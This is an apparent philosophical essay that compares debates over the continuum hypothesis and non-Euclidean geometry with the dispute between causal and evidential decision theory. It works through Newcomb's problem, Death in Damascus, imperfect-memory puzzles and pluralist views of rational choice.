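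Hamkins considers the good objection that his imaginary mathematicians might drop the continuum hypothesis. Even without it, they could single out one system of hyperreals, because it fits inside all the others. He replies that if the hypothesis is false, other systems may be equally natural candidates for the hyperreals, whereas the hypothesis makes them all the same. He may be right, but it is hard to be confident about what mathematicians would have done in an imagined history.

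He doesn't claim that mathematicians should now accept the hypothesis for this reason. In actual history, they made calculus rigorous without infinitesimals long before Robinson, so few of them feel the need for a unique system. He also allows that other histories might have led them to adopt axioms that make the hypothesis false.

The theorems are the same in both histories, but people care about different consequences by the time they consider the axiom. If Hamkins is right, extrinsic justification can be partly an accident of history, even when everyone reasons well. Someone who believes in a single universe of sets can resist this conclusion by saying that the imaginary mathematicians found a good argument that the real ones overlooked. Hamkins accepts that his story can serve as such an argument.

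### What similar evidence would look like in decision theory

To argue for a decision theory in this way, one would need verdicts that people find plausible before they choose a theory. There are many, for example that one should not pay for something one could have for free, but CDT and EDT usually agree about them. When the theories disagree, as in Newcomb's problem, people also disagree about what is more obvious.

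The history of determinacy suggests looking for unexpected connections instead. If people who start with CDT and people who start with EDT reach the same choice, that choice might gain support from both. Two lines of research have found agreement of this kind.

### Deliberating about Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Ellery Eells argued in the 1980s that a careful follower of EDT will take both boxes. Whatever lets the predictor forecast the agent's choice presumably affects that choice through her beliefs and desires. If she knows what these are, her choice gives her no further evidence about the opaque box. She should then think the box is equally likely to be full whichever option she chooses, and taking both gets her an extra $1,000.

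Brian Skyrms tested this idea with a model of how someone deliberates. The agent begins unsure what she will do, and becomes more confident that she will choose whichever act currently looks better. In Newcomb's problem she may start by leaning towards one box. As she becomes more certain of her choice, she learns more about herself, and the choice gives her less evidence about the box. Eventually the two acts look equally good and she stops, almost but not completely sure that she will take one box.

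With the usual prizes, a follower of EDT prefers taking one box only if it raises the probability of the million by more than $1,000/$1,000,000, or 0.1 percentage points. For a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the difference starts at 98 points. Skyrms's agent gets stuck when it has fallen to 0.1.

In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger (2023) sees no reason for her to stop there. Her choice is still evidence about the box, so she can learn more by examining her own attitudes. In his model she keeps doing so even when the acts look equally good. Once the difference falls below 0.1 points, taking both boxes looks better, and she becomes certain that she will take both. She reaches this result from almost any starting point, regardless of exactly how fast she learns about herself.

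The model requires the agent to know herself very well, since she has to remove about 99.9% of the original difference. Lewis objected to Eells that decision theory should also advise people who do not know themselves so well. Huttegger replies that the aim is to compare the best versions of the two theories, and that CDT makes heavy demands too. But he accepts that the two theories can still disagree if the agent thinks the predictor knows something about how she decides that she cannot discover. He thinks such an agent does not fully control her choice, because something other than her beliefs, desires and decision rule affects it.

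An evidential theorist who favours one box might say that this is exactly the situation Nozick described. The predictor is impressive because it seems to know people's choices better than they do themselves. The disagreement disappears under the model's conditions, but the model gives no reason to prefer either theory when those conditions are absent.

Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, finds that the agreement does not extend to another well-known problem. Tereza meets Death in Damascus, and he tells her that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay or flee to Aleppo, and Death is good at predicting where she will be. Survival is worth 10 to her, death is worth 0, and fleeing costs 1:

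| | Death goes to Damascus | Death goes to Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 10 |
| Flee | 9 | −1 |

Let s be the probability that Death goes to Aleppo if she stays, and f the probability that he goes there if she flees. For a follower of EDT, staying is worth 10s and fleeing is worth 9 − 10f. So she should stay if s + f is greater than 0.9, and flee if it is less.

As Tereza learns about herself, s and f move towards each other. Khan thinks it plausible that they meet in the middle, since Tereza has no reason to trust one more than the other. But then their sum never changes, so her initial opinions decide what she does. If s is 0.01 and f is 0.99, the sum is 1 and she ends up certain to stay. If f is only 0.8, the sum is 0.81 and she ends up certain to flee.

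Under CDT, by contrast, as soon as Tereza leans towards one city, she has reason to expect Death there and to prefer the other. Some causal theorists conclude that she should flee with a probability a little below one half, using a random device if she has one. Huttegger's model can lead a follower of EDT to the same probability, but only if s and f approach each other in some other way and at just the right speed. Khan considers this contrived. In Newcomb's problem the details of deliberation do not matter, because the two acts look equally good only when s and f (now the probabilities that the box is full) differ by a fixed amount, and the agent always passes that point as the difference shrinks to zero.

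### The best policy in advance

The other line of research concerns people who lose track of where they are. In a puzzle that Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published in 1997, a driver will pass two exits that look the same, and when she reaches one she cannot remember whether she has already passed the other. Leaving at the first is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. If she continues at each exit with probability p, the average value of her trip is:

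4 × p × (1 − p) + 1 × p² = 4p − 3p²

This is highest when p is 2/3, and the trip is then worth 4/3. The question is whether she will still want to follow this plan when she reaches an exit.

The answer depends on how likely she thinks it is that she is at the first one. Philosophers disagree about beliefs of this sort, and usually discuss them using the case of Sleeping Beauty, who will wake once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, with no memory of any earlier waking. "Thirders" say that when she wakes she should give heads a probability of 1/3, because only a third of such wakings follow heads. "Halfers" say 1/2, because she was certain to wake at least once and so has learned nothing new about the coin.

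Suppose the driver is a thirder who follows CDT. If she plans to continue with probability 2/3, she reaches the second exit on two trips in three, so 3/5 of all her visits to an exit are to the first. She treats what she does at the other exit as fixed. The values are:

- leave now: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6
- continue: 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6

Since the two are equal, she has no reason to abandon the plan.

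Suppose she is a halfer who follows EDT. Every trip reaches an exit, so reaching one tells her nothing about how the trip will go. She also treats her choice as evidence of what she does at the other exit, so she evaluates each p by the same formula as before she set out and again settles on 2/3. Her choice depends on her beliefs as well as her decision theory, because a thirder who follows EDT would count the longer trips twice and choose a p of about 0.53, which makes the average trip worth only 1.28.

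Briggs proved a related result in 2010 about bets that guarantee a loss. Thirders can avoid these bets by following CDT, and halfers by following EDT. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer studied a wide range of problems with imperfect memory and found that both combinations always allow the policy that is best in advance.

This resembles the case for determinacy more closely than Huttegger's result does, because people with conflicting views about both choice and belief can support the same policy. But allowing a policy is weaker than recommending it. Suppose someone wakes twice, with no memory of the other waking, and presses a red or a blue button each time. She gets $10 if she presses red both times, $1 if she presses blue both times, and nothing otherwise. EDT recommends red. CDT allows her to press red both times, but if she expects to press blue at the other waking, it recommends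 blue now and gives her no reason to switch.

The result can even make CDT recommend taking one box if the predictor makes her forecast by running an exact copy of the agent. Suppose the agent cannot tell whether she is the copy, and in either case wants the original to get the money. If she gives each possibility a probability of 1/2, taking one box has an even chance of causing the million to be there and an even chance of costing the original $1,000. On average, it is worth $499,500 more than taking both.

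The two lines of research lead to opposite answers in Newcomb's problem. Huttegger argues that followers of EDT will take both boxes, assuming that the agent can learn everything relevant about how she decides. If she instead cannot tell which of two agents she is, the argument about copies leads followers of CDT to take one box. Anyone who uses either agreement between EDT and CDT as evidence about the original problem has to say how the predictor makes forecasts, which Nozick's description leaves open.

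## Whether several decision theories can all be right

Pluralists about set theory think that rival theories of sets can all be true because each is true of something different, and some philosophers have defended pluralist views of decision theory too. People who look for decisive evidence about infinite sets or Newcomb's problem usually assume instead that only one answer is right. The obvious difficulty for pluralism about decision theory is that people use a decision theory to choose, and in Newcomb's problem they can't both take the $1,000 and leave it.

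### Many universes of sets

Hamkins (2012), in *Is the Dream Solution of the Continuum Hypothesis Attainable?*, argues that nobody will settle the continuum hypothesis by finding a new axiom that everyone accepts. Someone would have to propose a principle about sets that mathematicians find obviously true, then use it to prove or refute the hypothesis. Hamkins thinks that once a principle was shown to settle the hypothesis, mathematicians would no longer find it obviously true.

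His reason is that set theorists have worked for decades both in universes where the hypothesis is true and in universes where it is false, and both kinds seem to contain perfectly good sets. He compares the hypothesis to a light switch, because forcing takes set theorists from a universe where it is true to one where it is false, and on to another where it is true. Accepting an axiom that implied only one kind of universe existed would be like accepting that only Brooklyn exists after visiting Manhattan.

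In 1986 Chris Freiling proposed an axiom based on throwing two darts at the real number line. Suppose a function f assigns a countable set of real numbers to each real number. The first dart lands on x and the second on y. Since f(x) is countable, it takes up a negligible part of the line, so the second dart will almost certainly miss it. The order of the throws should not matter, so x is almost certainly outside f(y) too. Freiling's axiom is the weaker claim that, for every such f, there is at least one pair of numbers x and y where y is outside f(x) and x is outside f(y).

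This modest-sounding axiom implies that the continuum hypothesis is false. If the hypothesis were true, one could order the real numbers so that each has only countably many predecessors. Let f(x) be the countable set consisting of x and its predecessors. For any two numbers, the earlier one then belongs to the later one's set. But the axiom requires a pair in which neither number belongs to the other's set.

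According to Hamkins, many mathematicians find Freiling's dart argument appealing but change their minds about his axiom when they learn that it implies the continuum hypothesis is false. Critics objected that Freiling assumed a certain set in the plane has a well-defined area, when they knew of many sets that do not. Mathematicians now usually treat the axiom as a curious way of restating that the hypothesis is false. Many also find it obvious that a smaller set has fewer subsets than a larger one. ZFC does not prove this for infinite sets, and set theorists, who know many universes of sets where it fails, almost never want it as an axiom.

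Familiarity with the alternatives does not always have this effect, though. Set theorists also know universes without the axiom of choice, and most still accept the axiom. Hamkins can reply that mathematicians adopted it before they explored those universes. He imagines a history in which the principle about subsets became an axiom early and survived in the same way. But then his argument is mainly about what people with a certain training will find obvious. He may be right about that even if the continuum hypothesis has a true answer that they cannot recognise.

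Arguments like Woodin's support an axiom by its consequences, so the axiom does not need to be obvious. Hamkins also challenges people who argue this way to explain why set theorists' experience of the opposite answer was an illusion. A believer in a single universe might reply that the other universes are only models described inside the real one. This position is coherent, but it is hard to see what evidence could show that one universe is real and the rest are only models.

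On Hamkins's "multiverse" view, there are many concepts of set, each with its own universe, and all of these universes are real. He regards the continuum hypothesis as settled, because set theorists know in great detail how it holds in some universes and fails in others.

### What pluralism adds to the theorems

Everyone accepts the theorems about forcing, so a pluralist has to say what else she believes. Ted Sider, in *Hamkins on Set-theoretic Pluralism*, asks what it means to call a universe "fully real". He also considers the related view that every mathematical object that could exist does exist. If this only means that every consistent theory has a model, it is trivially true for theories in ordinary first-order logic, and people who believe in a single universe can accept it too.

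Clarke-Doane, in *Realism, Objectivity and Evaluation*, sees a philosophical advantage in pluralism. If there is only one universe of sets, which has no effect on anybody, it is hard to explain how mathematicians' beliefs came to match it. If there are enough universes, people who accept the axiom of choice can be right about sets, and people who reject it can be right about something similar, which he calls "shmets".

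In *Safety and Pluralism in Mathematics*, James Andrew Smith doubts that pluralism can make everyone right so easily. An expert might reject the axiom of choice, know all about pluralism, and still insist that she is denying exactly what her colleagues assert. A pluralist who wants to count her as right has to say that she is mistaken about what she means. That requires a strong theory of meaning as well as many mathematical universes.

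Clarke-Doane also makes an exception for arithmetic. By Gödel's theorem, if ZFC is consistent, it stays consistent when one adds the false claim that ZFC is inconsistent. A pluralist who counted every consistent theory as true would have to say that ZFC is consistent in some senses and not in others. Smith reports that Clarke-Doane finds this "too much to swallow" and counts a theory as true only if it gets ordinary arithmetic right. So even a committed pluralist about sets thinks some mathematical questions have only one answer.

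### Permissibility without sharp edges

Adam Bales argues in *Decision-Theoretic Pluralism* that it can be indeterminate whether an act is rationally permissible. Similarly, a patch of paint may be a borderline case of red. We can make "red" precise in different ways, called sharpenings, and the patch will count as red on some but not on others. Bales thinks that CDT and EDT are each a sharpening of "rationally permissible". They permit different acts in Newcomb's problem, so on his view it is indeterminate whether taking one box is permissible and whether taking both is.

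An agent who learns this still needs to know what she may choose. In *Indeterminate permissibility and choiceworthy options*, Bales (2017) examines several general rules for such cases. One rule is that if no option is definitely permissible, she may choose any option that is permissible on at least one sharpening. Bales rejects this rule because of the following example.

Alice is about to enter a cabinet, and it is indeterminate whether the person who comes out will be Alice. She can arrange for that person to receive $20,000, to receive $1, or to watch her brother receive $100,000. She most wants her brother to have the money if she will be there to watch, but would rather he got nothing if she won't be. She does not care what a stranger receives. On the sharpening where the person who comes out is a stranger, $1 and $20,000 are tied as the best options, so choosing $1 is permissible.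 But it would be absurd to choose $1, since $20,000 is better if Alice comes out and no worse if she doesn't.

Bales therefore rules out any option if another is better on some sharpening and at least as good on all of them. This rule excludes neither act in Newcomb's problem, because each is strictly better under one of the theories. Without a further restriction, the agent may take one box or two.

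He also develops a rule for people who want to hedge, which adds up an option's value on each sharpening. One can apply it to Newcomb's problem by measuring value in dollars and letting p be the causal theorist's probability that the opaque box is full:

- one box: $990,000 from EDT + p × $1,000,000 from CDT
- two boxes: $11,000 from EDT + (p × $1,000,000 + $1,000) from CDT

Taking one box comes out ahead by $978,000. Reversing this would require giving CDT more than 979 times as much weight as EDT. The rule favours whichever theory assigns the larger difference in value between the acts, and a causal theorist has little reason to defer to a large number from a calculation she thinks is irrelevant. The two rules also disagree, since one allows either act and the other allows only taking one box.

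### Different theories for different problems

Jack Spencer (2019) thinks in *Rational Monism and Rational Pluralism* that there is always a fact about which acts are permissible, but that what makes them permissible varies. It may be their causal expected value on one occasion and something else on another.

One of his examples is a problem that CDT seems to get wrong. An envelope contains $40, and two opaque boxes, A and B, contain $100 between them. The agent may take one of the three. A reliable predictor who wants to frustrate her put all $100 in B if he predicted she would take A, all of it in A if he predicted B, and $50 in each box if he predicted the envelope. Whatever the agent believes, the causal expected values of the boxes add up to $100, so at least one is worth $50 or more. CDT therefore never permits taking the envelope, even though any box she chooses will probably be empty.

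Spencer thinks she should take the envelope, as EDT recommends. But he also thinks that one should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so he cannot adopt EDT. He gets both verdicts by limiting what can be an agent's reason for acting. In his view, the fact that an act is best by some measure can be her reason only if the act would still be best by that measure once she knew she was going to do it. Taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem passes this test for causal expected value, because it still gets her an extra $1,000 when she is sure she will do it. But in the envelope problem, as soon as she settles on A, she expects the money to be in B, so she cannot act on causal expected value and has to use something else.

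A simple rule would be to follow CDT when it passes the test and EDT otherwise. Spencer prefers a more gradual version. On his account, CDT holds fixed the laws of nature and everything in the past that the agent cannot control, and EDT holds none of it fixed. Intermediate measures hold fixed the laws and the past only up to some earlier moment. He thinks the agent should hold fixed as much as she can while still having an act that passes the test. In the envelope problem, she can hold the past fixed only up to a moment before the forecast, which makes the envelope worth $40 and each box almost nothing.

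Spencer needs a reason to start from CDT's end of the range. He scores each measure by the value the agent expects from following it. In a simulation of 15,000 random problems, with CDT's average score set to 1, three intermediate measures scored between 0.965 and 0.978, and EDT scored 0.964. But he calculates these scores using the agent's probabilities before she takes her act as evidence, as CDT does, so CDT was bound to come first. An evidential theorist would want to calculate them differently. Spencer replies that he has found no plausible scoring method that favours EDT without sometimes ranking it above doing what is actually best. This is a fair challenge, though he does not claim to have proved that nobody could meet it.

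Another of his examples is a problem for the usual representation theorems. One of two boxes, white or black, contains $100. The agent receives the contents of the box she points to, plus $5 if she points with her right hand. A predictor put the money in the box he expected her not to choose. He is right 90% of the time if she uses her right hand, but only 50% of the time if she uses her left. Under EDT, pointing with the left hand is worth $50 and pointing with the right is worth $15. Spencer agrees that she should use her left hand.

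Now suppose she may point only to the white box. Pointing with her right hand gets her $5 more whatever the box contains, and he thinks she should do that. The usual theorems imply that a permissible act remains permissible when other options are removed. If he is right about both cases, some of the conditions in those theorems are not requirements of reason. But a follower of CDT would reject his first verdict and a follower of EDT would reject his second, so the example persuades only people who share his intuitions about both.

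Spencer accepts that one could turn this pluralism into a single theory by defining a complicated measure that gives its verdict in every problem, but he thinks it would be hard to explain why anyone should care about that measure. His view also offers little to an evidential theorist who wants to take one box in Newcomb's problem, because he holds that the determinate answer is to take both. Bales holds that the problem has no determinate answer.

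### Why a choice is harder to divide than an axiom

Pluralism makes a dispute over the axiom of choice look much less serious. Clarke-Doane compares the dispute to one over Euclid's axiom of parallels, which holds in some geometries and fails in others. People who know this can still ask which kind of set they have been talking about, but they will learn more about their language than about sets.

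One can try the same thing with Newcomb's problem. Say that an agent "causally ought" to take the option with the highest causal expected value, and "evidentially ought" to take the option with the highest evidential expected value. She then causally ought to take both boxes and evidentially ought to take one. Both claims are true, but she still has to decide how many boxes to take.

Clarke-Doane thinks this problem is very general. In 1903 the philosopher G. E. Moore argued that however fully one describes an act in factual terms, one can still ask whether it is good. Clarke-Doane extends the argument to facts about what one ought to do. For any kind of "ought", there could be a similar kind that requires the opposite, and someone who knew what both require would still have to decide which to follow. A perfect expert on English could tell her which kind the word "ought" refers to, but she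 would still not know what to do.

Clarke-Doane's *Précis of Morality and Mathematics* (2024) uses this to divide up philosophy. Questions about logic, about what is possible, and about how parts make up wholes go with mathematics, because reality is rich enough for each side to be right about something. Questions about ethics, politics, aesthetics and what to believe go with morality, because they require a single answer. He puts prudential reasoning, which concerns one's own interests, with morality. Newcomb's problem presumably belongs there too, since it is about what someone who wants money should do.

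Mathematicians also make practical decisions, such as which axioms to use. One objection to Clarke-Doane is that pluralism does not settle these either, so mathematics and morality are not so different. He replies that nobody expects to learn what to do from facts about sets, whereas guiding action is the main purpose of facts about what one ought to do. Another difference is that mathematicians can postpone their decision or divide it up. They can assume the axiom of choice in one proof and work without it in another, whereas the agent in Newcomb's problem chooses only once.

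Matti Eklund (2020), in *The Normative Pluriverse*, points out that having to arrive at one answer does not mean that there is one correct answer, or that another rational person would arrive at the same one. A shopper choosing between two identical tins of soup has to pick one, though neither is the right tin. Clarke-Doane thinks practical questions demand a single answer simply because people can only do one thing, not because facts make one answer correct. His argument therefore shows that pluralism leaves the agent with a decision to make, but it does not support either CDT or EDT.

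### Whether accepting an "ought" settles the matter

Sharon Berry, in *Morality and Mathematics Book Review*, doubts that people can accept that they ought to do something and still regard whether to do it as an open question. She suggests that part of understanding the word "ought" is intending to do what you accept you ought to do, unless you are conflicted or weak-willed. Learning that other people use a different standard might make someone think again, but they would then be reconsidering what they really ought to do, not choosing between two kinds of "ought".

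This seems true of most decision theorists. Once a convinced causal theorist concludes that she ought to take both boxes, she does not go on to wonder whether to take them. On Berry's view, "causally ought" and "evidentially ought" are labels for two calculations, and the agent has not said what she ought to do until she sides with one of them.

Clarke-Doane (2026) answers a similar reply in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*. Timothy Williamson had argued that some truths about value do not depend on what anyone thinks, and that people know many of them. Clarke-Doane grants this but denies that such knowledge settles what to do. One might reply that knowing what one ought to do just is settling what to do. If "settling" describes a factual relation, one can define a rival relation that connects the rival "ought" to action, and the agent has to choose between the two relations. If it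 means committing herself to an act, she closes her question by making that commitment, not by learning another fact.

Berry could probably accept the second description, because her account already relies on what the agent intends. They would then agree that further true statements about CDT and EDT are not enough and that the agent has to take a side. But Berry doubts that taking a side means regarding one's choice as specially suited to the facts, since someone could firmly take both boxes without believing that the universe favours causal theorists.

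A causal theorist might instead say that her "ought" is special because causation is part of the structure of the world, whereas evidence depends on what a person happens to know. Clarke-Doane discusses the general idea that one kind of "ought" could be more natural than its rivals. He borrows an example from Eklund in which two communities use the word "tasty" for different foods, and the foods one of them likes all contain a certain chemical element. Nobody would conclude that this community has better taste. Similarly, even if causation is more fundamental than evidence, one can ask why that should matter to someone choosing between one box and two. If "natural" already means worth acting on, the evidential theorist can say that her own "ought" is natural in a rival sense.

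He also suggests that people may not need facts about what they ought to do. Someone who sees a drowning child needs to know that the child is in danger and that she can help, but she does not need to know that helping would be good. This is plausible for the drowning child, but in Newcomb's problem, people who agree on all the facts about their situation still choose differently.

The argument makes rival kinds of "ought" very easy to find, a weakness that affects decision theory in particular. Eklund invents one that matches the ordinary "ought" except that it never requires helping somebody across the street on a Thursday. This rival exists in some sense, but nobody needs to worry about it. He thinks a rival matters only if some community could have a word for it that guides their choices just as "ought" guides ours. The word would have to guide them because of what it means, not merely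 because they believe a certain theory.

Causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) may not pass this test. Their followers use the word "rational" in the same language and think they disagree about the same thing, like Smith's expert who insists that she is denying exactly what her colleagues assert. If they are right about what they mean, at least one side is wrong about Newcomb's problem, however many calculations we can define.

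Someone who thinks permissibility is indeterminate has a simpler reply to Clarke-Doane. If the agent may take one box or two, she can just pick, as the shopper picks between equally good tins of soup. This reply is coherent, but both camps would have to give up a good deal to accept it. Each camp thinks the other's choice costs the agent money, so neither regards the two acts as equally good. Bales's rules for such cases also conflict with each other, so the agent would first have to decide which rule to follow.

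### What a developer would have to decide

A developer who accepts pluralism still has to build a system that makes a choice when it faces a predictor. If she leaves the system free to follow either theory whenever they disagree, on the grounds that both acts are permissible, it could lose money for nothing. Suppose it can pay $1 to change its choice before it acts. It could pay to switch from one box to two because CDT favours taking two, and then pay to switch back because EDT favours taking one. It would end up with its original choice and $2 less, although each payment was permissible under one of the theories.

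Copies of the system could also do badly. In the twins' problem, two copies that each toss a coin to decide whether to cooperate will get $500,500 each on average, but would get $1,000,000 each if both cooperated. The developer therefore has a practical reason to choose one policy and keep to it, even if she thinks another would have been equally rational. She does not have this freedom if she follows Spencer. Defecting passes his test, as taking both boxes does, so two systems that follow his theory will do as badly as two that follow CDT.

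The developer's decision may be easier than the system's, because building a system has effects of its own. If the predictor bases the forecast on the finished system, building one that takes one box causes the opaque box to be full 99% of the time. Building it is therefore the right choice under both CDT and EDT. If she is building both twins, making them cooperate is also the right choice under both theories.

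CDT and EDT differ on what the developer should build if the predictor filled the box before she started work, using facts she can no longer change. Under CDT she should build a system that takes both boxes, and under EDT one that leaves the $1,000. She is facing Newcomb's problem herself, and pluralism about decision theory does not settle which system she should build.

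## Non-Euclidean geometry and decision theories fitted to environments

Mathematicians accept several geometries, but a surveyor or astronomer has to work with one of them, much as a developer has to build a system that makes one choice. Astronomers have an advantage because they can measure the space they want to describe. Decision theorists might copy them by asking which theory suits the environment an agent will face, instead of searching for a single correct theory.

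### How the dispute over parallel lines ended

According to Euclid's fifth postulate, if a straight line crosses two others and the interior angles on one side add up to less than two right angles, the two lines, extended far enough, will meet on that side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nineteenth Century Geometry* explains that people wanted a proof of this because lines whose angles fall only slightly short of two right angles approach each other very slowly, and some curves approach a line forever without reaching it.

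In the seventeenth century John Wallis derived Euclid's parallel postulate from the assumption that figures can have the same shape but different sizes, which needed a proof of its own. Girolamo Saccheri supposed that the postulate was false and derived a consequence that he called "repugnant to the nature of the straight line". But he had taken his idea of a straight line from Euclid, so he was assuming what he wanted to prove. In 1763 G. S. Klügel examined many attempted proofs and concluded that all were faulty. Few people took these failures as a reason for doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Geometry* quotes Pierre-Simon Laplace, who wrote in 1796 that the attempts had been futile but that nobody could doubt the postulate.

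Euclid's parallel postulate allows exactly one line through a given point that never meets a given line in the same plane. In the 1820s Nikolai Lobachevsky and János Bolyai independently assumed that there are many such lines and worked out the geometry that follows. In this geometry there are no rectangles, and the angles of a triangle add up to less than two right angles, by an amount proportional to the triangle's area. Carl Friedrich Gauss had been working in the same direction but did not publish because he feared a scandal.

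Neither man found a contradiction, but one might have turned up later. In 1868 Eugenio Beltrami removed this worry by describing the new geometry inside an ordinary disc. A "line" is a chord of the disc, and he defined distance so that the edge is infinitely far from the centre. Given a chord and a point not on it, many chords pass through the point without meeting the first one inside the disc. So Euclid's fifth postulate fails there, while his other axioms hold.

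The mathematician Henri Poincaré later explained the logic of such models in a chapter available online as *Poincaré on non-Euclidean geometry*. He drew up a dictionary that translates each of Lobachevsky's terms into a term of Euclidean geometry, so that Lobachevsky's theorems become Euclidean theorems. If two of Lobachevsky's theorems contradicted each other, their translations would too, so his geometry is consistent if Euclidean geometry is. This is a relative consistency result, like Gödel's for the axiom of choice.

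The question of whether the postulate is true then split into one about pure mathematics and one about physical space. Clarke-Doane calls the mathematical question "patently misconceived" in *Objectivity and Evaluation*. The postulate is true of Euclidean lines and false of Lobachevsky's. Clarke-Doane thinks the physical question has a definite answer. Lobachevsky had looked for that answer by calculating the angles of triangles formed by stars, but his results were inconclusive.

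### Whether measurement can choose a geometry

Poincaré thought that better measurements would not settle whether space is Euclidean. Suppose an astronomer measures a huge triangle whose sides are rays of light and finds that its angles add up to less than 180 degrees. She can conclude either that light travels in straight lines and space is non-Euclidean, or that space is Euclidean and light travels along curves.

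He made the same point with an imaginary disc that gets colder towards the edge and in which everything shrinks as it cools. A traveller walking outwards shrinks along with her measuring rod, so her steps get shorter and she never reaches the edge. If the temperature falls in the right way, all measurements made inside the disc will fit Lobachevsky's geometry. The inhabitants will call their space non-Euclidean, while an outsider will call it Euclidean and attribute their measurements to the temperature, and both descriptions are self-consistent.

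Poincaré concluded that the axioms of geometry are conventions. He thought that asking whether Euclid's geometry is true is like asking whether the metric system is true, and that one geometry "can only be more convenient" than another. But he also thought that experience guides people's choice of conventions, and in the preface to *Science and Hypothesis* he held that people who moved to a sufficiently different world would have to adopt different ones.

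The Italian mathematician Federigo Enriques objected in 1906 that the outsider's description would be unreasonable for the disc's inhabitants. People can ordinarily tell that heat is distorting their measurements because they can change the heat and see what happens. The inhabitants cannot change theirs, even in principle, so Enriques thought they should treat the paths they measure as part of their space rather than as the effect of a force. Poincaré, who thought people could only have reasons to prefer one description to another, could answer that this is such a reason.

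Einstein (1921) argued in *Geometry and Experience* that axiomatic geometry alone implies nothing about real objects. "Practical geometry" adds the assumption that solid bodies can be arranged in the same ways as the ideal bodies of geometry, and experiment can then decide whether space is Euclidean. He summarised Poincaré's objection as the claim that experience tests only the sum of geometry (G) and the laws of physics (P), so one can keep any G by adjusting P.

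Einstein conceded that Poincaré was right in the long run. Real measuring rods consist of atoms, and a finished physics would explain how they behave instead of taking it for granted. But physics was far from finished, and Einstein said he could not have formulated the theory of relativity without practical geometry. He had considered measuring a rotating disc with rods that move with it. According to special relativity, moving rods contract along their direction of motion, so rods laid around the rim shorten and rods laid along a radius do not. The measured ratio of circumference to diameter is therefore no longer π. Einstein took this as a fact about geometry rather than a distortion of the rods, which was a decisive step towards general relativity.

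In general relativity, the geometry of space and time varies from place to place with the matter present. Poincaré had predicted that Euclid's geometry would always be the most convenient because it is the simplest, but physicists gave it up to get a better theory overall. He was still right that one could logically keep Euclid's geometry by adding enough distorting forces. Physicists settled on a geometry anyway because they agreed on how to connect it with their instruments.

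### When CDT and EDT must agree

Someone who follows the example of geometry will choose between CDT and EDT by looking at the world in which the agent will act. The choice matters only in some environments. To find them, let K describe everything relevant that the agent's act cannot affect, including what each act would cause. CDT weights each possible K by its probability, P(K), while EDT weights it by its probability given the act, P(K | A).

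If these background states are probabilistically independent of the acts, P(K | A) equals P(K) for every act, so the two theories give every act the same value.

This condition covers more cases than it may seem to. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* discusses a student who is more likely to pass an exam if she studies. Studying affects whether she passes, so passing is neither independent of studying nor a background state. Suppose there is a 50% chance that she will pass only if she studies, a 40% chance that she will pass either way, and a 10% chance that she will fail either way. If her choice is no evidence about which of these is true, then on both theories studying raises her chance of passing from 40% to 90%.

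Now suppose that people who decide to study tend to be people who would have passed anyway. Her decision is then good news about her ability, and EDT counts that news in favor of studying while CDT does not. The theories assign different values to studying, though both may still recommend it. They recommend different acts only when the value of the news outweighs the value of what the acts cause, as in Newcomb's problem.

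If a coin toss decides whether the opaque box is filled, EDT recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does, because the agent's choice is no evidence about the contents. *Egan and Agents* proposes imposing this independence wherever EDT would mislead an agent, by putting made-up, equal conditional probabilities into its formula. The two theories would then agree about Newcomb's predictor as well. An evidential theorist will reply that EDT does not mislead the agent in that case.

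Horwich (1985), in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem*, argues that people's intuitions about familiar decisions cannot settle the dispute between causal and evidential decision theory, because the two theories give the same results in normal circumstances. Neither side can therefore support its theory by pointing to a lifetime of good decisions. Astronomers had the same trouble with small triangles, because the angles of a triangle in Lobachevsky's geometry add up to less than 180 degrees by an amount that shrinks with the triangle's area. A triangle drawn on paper would look Euclidean whichever geometry was true.

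Horwich nevertheless rejects CDT for other reasons. He thinks it is more complex than EDT and has an arbitrary bias about time. A causal theorist can answer that the bias is not arbitrary, because people can affect the future but not the past. Horwich also objects that CDT implies that in some situations every possible act would be irrational. Death in Damascus is a plausible example, at least if Tereza cannot randomise.

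His remaining reason is that CDT separates what one ought to do from what one ought to hope for. In Newcomb's problem, a causal theorist who plans to take both boxes would be delighted to learn that she will take only one. She may find nothing wrong with that, because she distinguishes hoping for good news from acting well. The history of geometry suggests some caution about rejecting a theory for its complexity, since physicists had good reason to abandon Euclid's geometry even though it was simpler than its rivals.

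### Not knowing who filled the box

Fitting a rule to an environment is easy when the agent knows which environment she is in. Suppose instead that she cannot tell whether a 99% accurate predictor or a coin-tosser decided whether to fill the opaque box. The table gives the average payoff in each case, and also for a contrarian who predicts just as accurately but fills the box only if she expects the agent to take both boxes.

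| Who filled the box | One box | Two boxes | Gain from taking one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor | $990,000 | $11,000 | $979,000 |
| Coin-tosser | $500,000 | $501,000 | −$1,000 |
| Contrarian | $10,000 | $991,000 | −$981,000 |

Leave out the contrarian for now, and let q be the share of cases that involve a predictor. The average gain from taking one box is:

q × $979,000 − (1 − q) × $1,000 = q × $980,000 − $1,000

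This is positive when q is more than 1/980, or about 0.1%. An agent who meets a predictor in only one of every 500 encounters, and a coin-tosser in the rest, will therefore do better on average by always taking one box.

One might conclude that a sensible agent should take one box unless she is almost certain that she will never meet a predictor. But the figure of 0.1% depends on leaving out the contrarian. If r is the share of contrarians, the average gain becomes:

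(q − r) × $980,000 − $1,000

Taking one box now pays more on average only if predictors outnumber contrarians by more than about 0.1% of all cases. An agent who gives the two kinds equal weight, because she has no idea which is more common, should take both boxes. A slight change in her weights can change the answer, and nothing in Newcomb's problem determines what the weights should be.

Even if everyone agrees on the weights, a causal theorist has a deeper objection, which is that comparing the average winnings of one-boxers and two-boxers is EDT's own calculation. This is why, with only predictors and coin-tossers, one-boxers start to receive more on average at the same overall forecast accuracy, 50.05%, at which EDT begins to favour one box. For CDT, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more in every row of the table, and so under any weights.

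The causal theorist therefore denies that the averages measure what an act achieves. In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells similarly distinguishes success due to one's opportunities from success due to one's decisions.

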